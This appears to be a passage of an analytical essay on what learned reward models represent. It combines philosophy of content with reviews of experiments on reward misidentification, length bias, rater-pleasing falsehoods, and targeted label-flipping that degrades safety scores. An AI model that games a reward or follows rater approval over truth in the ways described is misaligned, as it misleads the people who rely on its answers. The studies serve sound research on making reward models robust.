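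Rhee's standard is useful because it shows the limits of single outputs. A cup detector can't distinguish a cup from a picture of one, explain its output or accept a correction, so CUP_ON_SHELF has almost no profile. A reward model's score is also only a number. If a reward model has anything like a profile for "truth", it must be in the internal states that produce the score.

### What a reward model has the function of tracking

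Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to the language model that receives the reward. The theory also has consequences for the reward model that supplies the reward, but they do not make the argument below, which extends theirs.

Training adjusts a reward model to agree with its raters. Suppose that they compare pairs of answers, one true and one false. In 90% of the pairs they choose the true answer, but in the remaining 10% the false answer sounds more expert and they choose that. Network T always scores the true answer two points higher, and network A always scores the answer that raters choose two points higher. Using the Bradley–Terry loss, their average losses are

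$$L_T = 0.9 \times 0.127 + 0.1 \times 2.127 \approx 0.33, \qquad L_A \approx 0.13$$

Training therefore favours A, which tracks approval. The two networks behave identically on pairs the raters judge correctly, so the difference in loss comes only from pairs the raters misjudge. Random rating errors would not favour A in this way, because they could not be predicted from the answers.

A frog that snaps at a pellet gets no food, but a reward model that scores a convincing falsehood highly isn't penalized in training if the raters chose it too. The model is like a frog in a pond where pellets are as nourishing as flies. On Millikan's approach, the frog's state represents food because food is what benefits the frog. By the same reasoning, the reward model represents approval, because matching the raters' approval is what lowers its loss. Neander's approach would lead to something narrower, such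 as the features of the text that the network responds to. The two approaches disagree about what the reward model represents, but neither implies that it represents truth when training uses only the raters' choices.

Raters often choose an answer because it is true, so truth helps to explain what the network has learned, but only through their choices. Given the same two answers and the same choice, the training update is identical whether the chosen answer is true or false.

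A better reply is that developers select reward models too. They can test several on verified answers and discard those that do badly, so truth has some influence on which models are kept. But choosing among a few finished networks is much coarser than adjusting all of a network's weights to fit its labels, and it catches only the errors the tests cover. Developers also *intend* the score to track truth, as a clockmaker intends a clock to tell the time. A high score for a falsehood is therefore an error by their standard, but the meaning this gives the score is derived from their intention.

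Better labels could change what the reward model tracks. In the example, if auditors corrected more than half of the misleading pairs, T would have a lower loss than A. The auditors would need to check the facts rather than only read the answers, as the raters did, because the false answer looks better in these pairs.

A language model trained against network A is one step further from the facts, because training preserves whatever raises A's score. On most questions the true answer scores higher, so states that carry facts remain useful, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion about them can still hold. On the rest, the false answer scores higher, even if the model represents the true one accurately. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports something similar. After training on human feedback, a model's claims followed the facts it had been given much less closely, though it had not become correspondingly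 confused about them. Evidence that a model represents the facts is therefore not enough to show that its answers have the function of reporting them.

### Armstrong's practical criterion

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed hedging between happy humans and videos of them, offers a way of assessing symbols that does not depend on their history. According to *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, a variable *X* inside an agent is a symbol for a variable *x* in a set of environments *E* if and only if knowing *X* lets one predict *x* well within *E*. One measure of this is mutual information, the amount by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *x*:

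$$I(X; x) = H(x) - H(x \mid X)$$

If a cup is on the shelf in half of all scenes, the uncertainty *H(x)* is one bit. The detector from the earlier example, which is 95% accurate in both directions, removes about 0.71 bits of it. If every scene without a cup on the shelf contains the photograph, which triggers the detector 99% of the time, the detector removes only about 0.01 bits. So the same token is a fairly good symbol for a cup on a shelf in one set of environments and almost useless in another.

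Armstrong's first example is a thermostat whose internal reading follows the temperature in a laboratory and in most ordinary rooms. The reading is too high if the thermometer is in the sun, and it may have nothing to do with the temperature if somebody replaces the wire from the thermometer. It still follows the current in the wire, so Armstrong says it measures current better than temperature. A person who wanted to know the temperature could move the thermometer into the shade.

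*Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* uses the example of detecting whether anybody has entered an empty greenhouse, rather than measuring temperature. An alarm on the door goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. It misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and the wind can set it off, so it tracks the circuit more closely than it tracks intruders. A heat-sensing camera works in more situations, but a burglar could spray its lens with infrared-blocking paint, and a bear could trigger it. A motivated human guard is harder to fool, and a person with plenty of time and money to add cameras and alarms is harder still. Armstrong expects a superintelligent robot to do best.

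These sets of environments overlap, but one does not always contain another. Somebody disguised as a table might get past the guard but not the camera. Armstrong adds that no computable agent can track intruders in every conceivable environment, so no symbol is perfectly grounded. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) therefore asks what an agent's symbols are grounded *as*, and in what contexts, rather than whether they are grounded.

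This gives a different answer to the frog puzzle. Armstrong imagines a network trained only on black cats and white dogs. In those environments its output is equally a symbol for "cat" and for "black", and no further fact settles which it means until somebody shows it a white cat or a black dog. A teleosemanticist would look for the answer in how the network came to respond as it does. Armstrong's approach is easier to apply, because one can test a network without knowing its history, but it does not provide a standard of error. When the wind sets off the door alarm, the criterion implies that the alarm is a poor symbol for intruders and a good one for the circuit, but somebody still has to specify which of the two it was supposed to represent.

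The criterion also depends on which variable one measures. A sleeping guard is a poor indicator of intruders but still knows what an intruder is, and Armstrong avoids this problem by assuming that the guard is motivated. Similarly, if a language model represents a fact but reports what raters prefer, its internal state could meet the criterion even though its answer does not.

For a reward, the set *E* needs particular care because a trained robot partly decides which scenes its camera sees. If the robot learns to hold up photographs, it moves the detector into environments where the detector's output is no longer informative. The designer therefore has to include in *E* the situations that training might lead the robot to create, as well as those that occurred during testing.

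### Four tests for the cup detector

Teleosemantics explains what would make an output mistaken, and Armstrong's criterion measures how far one can rely on the output, but neither covers everything a designer needs to know. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should separate content from correlation, explain error, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict the effects of changing them. *On measuring grounding* (2025) replaces a single verdict with several criteria, including faithfulness and robustness, and requires the mechanisms that give a symbol its meaning to lie within the agent. These ideas suggest four tests.

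The designer can begin by testing covariation across environments, checking the detector on different cups, in poor light, and with the cup under the shelf or in front of it, and then on anything a robot might use to fool it. The cup detector does well on ordinary scenes but fails on the photograph. The designer can reasonably conclude that CUP_ON_SHELF is a usable symbol for a cup on a shelf as long as the robot cannot reach a photograph or produce another convincing image.

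Intervention can distinguish between causes that occur together in observations. If the laboratory staff always switch on a lamp when they put a cup on the shelf, the detector could be responding to the lamp. The designer could test this by switching the lamp on without the cup and by putting the cup there in the dark. The designer could also intervene inside the network, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. If some internal state seems to encode the cup's position, changing it from "on the table" to "on the shelf" should make the detector fire. A probe might find a state that correlates perfectly with the cup's position but has no effect on the output, and such a state could not be what makes the token about the cup. A detector that passes this internal test could still be fooled by the photograph, which may put the network into the same state as a real cup.

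Examining the training history means finding out what the labels depended on. Suppose an engineer labelled each image after walking over to look at the shelf, while a contractor labelled copies of the images on a screen. If the images contained no photographs of cups, the two sets of labels could be identical, and the two resulting detectors could have the same weights. Under teleosemantics, the detectors can still have different functions, because the engineer's labels depended on the cup and the contractor's on how the image looked. Knowing this does not help the designer predict how the detectors will behave now, since they behave identically, but it does suggest where to look for failures and what further labelling would achieve. If later images included a photograph of a cup, the engineer's labels would teach the detector to ignore it, while the contractor's might teach it to fire.

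Those histories also affect whether the detector can be wrong. Firing at the photograph is a mistake if the detector's function came from the engineer's labels. If its function came from the contractor's labels, the detector may be doing exactly what it was trained to do, and the mistake was using it to detect cups. The detector can't register the problem in either case, because its only input is the image. A second sensor, such as a pressure pad on the shelf, would give a reading that conflicts with the camera's when the photograph is present. The program could act on that conflict, which would be a small amount of what Reynolds calls corrective control.

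## What learned reward models respond to in experiments

The cup detector is simple enough to examine by hand. Researchers have run some of the same tests on real reward models, though most studies run only one or two.

### Marking solutions without the questions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied four reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Developers train such models on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, so the score is supposed to be the probability that a solution is right. Xu and colleagues collected 32 solutions to each problem, altered part of the reward model's input, and measured how much the score changed.

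In experiments by Xu and colleagues, removing the question changed reward models' scores least, removing the second half of the solution often changed them more, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. In a second comparison, substituting the question from a different problem had a moderate effect, while replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a large effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the question.

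The second comparison is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the first. If a solution correctly adds three apples and five apples, and somebody changes the question to four apples and nine, the solution becomes wrong, so a perfect marker would also change its score. The first comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers it uses, so a maths teacher could mark many of these solutions without seeing the question.

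Xu and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over four sets of problems:

| Solver and reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
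| Llama 1B, Llama 8B (whole solution), best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 1B, Llama 8B (step by step), best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Selection with the Llama model that judges whole solutions added 10.4 points. It still added 7.4 points when the question was missing, but the benefit disappeared with the wrong question. A reward model that ignored the question would have done equally well in both of those cases, so these models use the question.

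These experiments changed the input directly, and they show that a reward model can get most of its information from the solution and still respond when the solution conflicts with the question. The large effect of deleting the working is harder to interpret because bare answers may be rare in the training data, so the scores could have changed just because the input was unfamiliar.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

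A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked how much the original language model still influences the reward model. They gave ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible reply. This takes more computation than sampling a few answers, but it always finds the highest-scoring token.

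An earlier study compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom". To test whether this was part of a pattern, Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Across 27 prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 prompts about the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

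The difference was already present in the language models underneath. To compare these directly, Christian and colleagues gave each token a score based on the probabilities *p* and *q* that the two models assign to it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps meaningless tokens from scoring highly. Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other. The difference in logarithms is 6.9, which is larger than the 3.9 for a word that goes from 1% to 50%. After weighting, the word scores about 1.0 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. When the score measured the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested.

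Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Gemma and a Llama model, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early on, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. With a different dataset, about 100,000 preferences were enough to mitigate the gap, but a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Another pair of Gemma- and Llama-based models still differed after more than 630,000 preferences, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

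This bears on the test of training history. The same preference labels produced different scores, so a designer cannot find out everything a reward model tracks by asking only what its labels depended on. The likely reason is that few of the labelled comparisons had anything to do with whether love is better than freedom, so training on them left most of that ranking as it was. Neither ranking is a factual error, and a designer could not predict from the preference data which one to expect. One-word answers are an unusual thing to score, but the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer replies.

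### Why length and formatting earn reward

Preference data can also teach a reward model to respond to things that have nothing to do with quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe the problem with a causal model. An answer *A* to a question *Q* has causal attributes *C(A)*, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes *S(A)*, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes:

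$$R^*(Q, A) = f\big(Q, C(A)\big)$$

Two answers that are equally accurate, relevant and so on should get the same reward, even if one is twice as long. But longer answers in the training data may be more accurate on average, because careful writers tend to explain more.

It may seem that a network with access to accuracy would have no use for length. But networks detect accuracy imperfectly, so length gives them extra evidence about which answer people chose. Suppose that a network's best guess about accuracy points to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs, that the longer answer is the preferred one in 65%, and that the two clues err independently. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the log odds of the preference, so the clues should contribute

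$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} \approx 1.39 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

The network fits its training data best when it adds 0.62 points for length. If headings and a confident tone are each as informative as length, and all three are independent, together they add 1.86 points and outweigh accuracy. The training data may contain few inaccurate answers with all three features, but a language model trained against the score can easily learn to write them.

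Researchers disagree about what makes an attribute spurious. Srivastava and colleagues mean one that does not determine quality, while Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, mean features that are not causally related to human labels. The definitions give different results when raters like long answers. Length then causes the label, so it is not spurious under Yang and colleagues' definition, although it adds nothing to the answer's quality. A method that perfectly removed everything spurious by that definition would still leave a reward model that tracks the raters' approval.

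### Three robot tasks

Researchers had studied the same problem in simulated robots, where they could compare a learned reward with the true one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained networks on 52,326 comparisons in each of three tasks, with labels generated from a known reward function. They tested each network on new comparisons, then trained a robot against it:

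| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for what the robot ended up doing than for the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so the robots had not simply failed to learn. The reward networks were accurate on situations like those in their training data, but the robots moved into different ones. Further experiments by Tien and colleagues suggest three reasons for this, which need different remedies.

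One reason is a gap in the training data. In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of the distance between them. A spoon ten centimetres in front of the mouth has a difference of +10, one at the mouth has 0, and one ten centimetres past it has −10. A network that rewards lower numbers ranks the first two correctly but wrongly ranks the third highest. The robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head because nearly all the training examples approached the patient from the front, and more examples of that kind would not have helped.

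The reaching task looks more like a failure of attention, in the everyday sense that the network had the relevant information but gave weight to something else. Its inputs included both the distance to the target and the speed of the joints, which happened to be slightly higher in good attempts. The robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the results drastically.

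The scratching task comes closest to a failure of **concept**. To scratch properly, the robot had to touch the right place, move far enough from its last point of contact, and not press too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the network every measurement it needed, removed the distractions, used perfect labels, and tried more data and larger networks. The network still didn't learn a usable reward. When they added a ready-made input indicating whether the robot had scratched, performance rose sharply. The network had not combined the original measurements into the concept the task required.

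A learned reward model can also fail because an input is missing. When the reward model for the feeding task couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward couldn't observe the food either but succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward model needed this information.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and they started with no knowledge of spoons or itches. A reward model built on a language model is much less likely to lack an everyday concept. But high accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't guarantee a good reward, as the robot that opened the wrong drawer showed in 2026. Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy could be a poor guide when choosing between reward models, because some that scored 99.5% on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others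 that scored 98.5%.

### Two remedies and the errors that remain

If the data do not separate accuracy from length, one solution is to make data that do. The method that Srivastava and colleagues propose, called Crome, uses a second language model to do this:

1. The language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, and changes as little else as it can. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.
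3. The method takes pairs of answers and attaches an unrelated question to them. Neither answer is now any good, so the reward model learns to score them equally.

For the equal pairs, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It has its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. If a reward model gives extra points for length, it will give them even when both answers are off the topic, and the loss will penalise it. Nobody has to think of length in advance.

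Yang and colleagues change the network instead of the data. Their method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, only one of which affects the score. A second predictor learns to identify the preferred answer from the other part, while training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. This is meant to put everything relevant to the preference in the first part and features such as length in the second.

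The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the right answer higher. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models. reWordBench changes RewardBench's examples in ways that should not affect their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | With the remedy | Still wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Srivastava and colleagues: RewardBench | 80.6 | 85.2 | 14.8 |
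| Srivastava and colleagues: reWordBench | 60.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |
| Yang and colleagues: maths, familiar datasets | 67.9 | 70.1 | 29.9 |
| Yang and colleagues: maths, new datasets | 83.0 | 85.6 | 14.4 |
| Yang and colleagues: dialogue, familiar datasets | 70.6 | 72.3 | 27.7 |
| Yang and colleagues: dialogue, new datasets | 59.7 | 62.3 | 37.7 |

Both remedies help on data that the reward models were not trained on. In Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment, which used a stronger language model to write the examples, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench to 87.8% and beat an earlier remedy on 21 of the 23 kinds of rewording. But rewording still causes many errors even with Crome. Some of the remaining errors in dialogue may be in the labels, because people often disagree about which of two replies is better, but this disagreement can't explain why a paraphrase changes the result.

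The improvement was larger when Yang and colleagues trained language models against the rewards. On familiar maths datasets, a model got 66.9% of final answers right before this training, 67.8% after training against an ordinary reward model, and 74.0% after training against CausalRM. On the harder of the two datasets, training against the ordinary reward model lowered the model's accuracy. Another remedy, InfoRM, had been about as accurate as the ordinary reward model in pairwise comparisons, but training against it cut the share of correct answers to 48.0% while the reward kept rising. Pairwise accuracy was therefore as misleading here as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

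In another experiment, Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on data in which the phrase was equally common in both. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar datasets was 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. This test is more informative than a benchmark score because the researchers controlled the training data and knew that the phrase should not affect the reward.

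It is less clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, then in training pairs where only one answer had it, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. The part of the representation that determines the score is trained to predict preferences, so training would have favored including the phrase there. The second predictor would, if anything, have pushed the phrase out of the other part. Perhaps the method's limit on how much information the first part can hold explains the resistance. The result is encouraging, but the training objective alone doesn't distinguish a cause from a reliable correlate.

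Crome has a different limitation, because it relies on a language model to determine what counts as accurate. If that model reproduces a common falsehood, it may add the falsehood to an answer it is meant to improve, and the reward model will learn to score answers containing it higher. The reward model is then less influenced by length, but it is no better connected to the facts than the language model that wrote its examples.

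### Features inside reward models

Experiments that change the input treat the reward model as a black box. Researchers also examine the model's internal state with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent this state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature is supposed to correspond to something a person can recognise.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, computes its score directly from them:

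$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features after reading passages that activated them. Features described as "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" had positive weights, and the feature described as "harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight.

These descriptions need some caution. One of the passages that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This is a stock closing line with no ethical content, so the feature may partly respond to the polite way assistants discuss ethics. GPT-4o chose the feature's name, which, like the spelling of CUP_ON_SHELF, does not affect the score.

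To test whether features control the score, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight. Scores for preferred responses to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. The formula guarantees part of this result, because if a feature adds 0.04 points to a score, doubling its weight must add another 0.04. But it doesn't guarantee that the feature will be active mainly on preferred responses to safety questions. The researchers chose the feature using one dataset and tested it on another, so the result is evidence that the feature covaries with safe responses, but not that it represents safety rather than the usual wording of a refusal.

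Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find which training examples matter. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, identified 32 safety-related features, and used these to rank the comparisons. They then reversed the labels on the highest-ranked comparisons and trained new reward models from scratch. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary conversation. When they reversed a random 5%, the safety score was 92.8.

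This connects the features to the training history, although Shi and colleagues did not change the features themselves. It also shows that reward models can withstand many random errors but not a few well-chosen ones, which matches the expected difference between careless raters and raters who share a bias.

GPT-4o described their highest-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more active in the preferred, safer responses than in the rejected ones. A likely explanation is that a good refusal mentions the harm being refused. If so, the feature represents harm as a topic, and the description is wrong to say that it captures content that engages in or promotes harm.

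Reading a network's features or components can also give the wrong idea of what causes its scores. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared two ways of measuring how much each component matters in two widely used reward models. The first is to calculate exactly how many points each component contributes to the score. This is possible because the score is a weighted sum of the network's final internal state, which is itself the sum of what each component has added. The second is to replace a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measure how the score changes. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of components was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Nadaf suggests that other components compensate when one changes, which a list of contributions can't reveal.

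The same problem affects sparse autoencoders in ordinary language models. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example in which the feature most associated with the answer "Turkish" had almost no effect when the researchers switched it off. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of the answer from 0.349 to 0.403.

A feature's name can be misleading even before anyone tests the feature's effects. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes an attempt to find features of good reasoning by comparing maths solutions that had earned high and low rewards. The main difference was whether the solution was complete. Statistics based only on which words a solution contained ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one 75% to 83% of the time. The rewards came from checking the answers,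 so a faulty rater did not cause the problem. Good solutions are usually complete, so the comparison could not separate good reasoning from completeness.

SARM, Zhang and colleagues' model, at least shows that a reward model can be easier to inspect without being less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, it scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 67.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these models date from 2025 and the ranking is out of date. SARM scored 91.3 on safety but only 42.5 on checking whether a response follows precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had the highest score in the comparison on precise instructions, at 46.9. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a judge most when it has something definite to check, though one model is little evidence for it.

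### Reward models that look at pictures

For physical tasks, developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take both images and text. The developer describes the task in words, and the model scores a recording of the robot's attempt. This appears to solve the problem that Tien and colleagues had with scratching, because a model trained on a large collection of captioned pictures already has concepts like "drawer" and "towel".

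The mistakes of such models are therefore more likely to come from data, attention or perception. Robometer's high scores for opening the wrong drawer look like a data problem, since wrong drawers were as easy to overlook as spoons behind the head. The full marks for a toy monkey hanging above a towel look more like a perception problem, since the model had to judge from a flat image whether the two objects were touching. Asking a model to reason before scoring may not help much if it has misread the image.

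A developer could find out which kind of failure is responsible by having the model name the open drawer before it scores the attempt. If it names the wrong drawer, it needs a better view, such as one from a second camera. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer, and the model correctly identifies the bottom one as open but still gives a high score, better vision won't help. The developer would need to train it on attempts in which the robot opens the wrong drawer and gets no reward.
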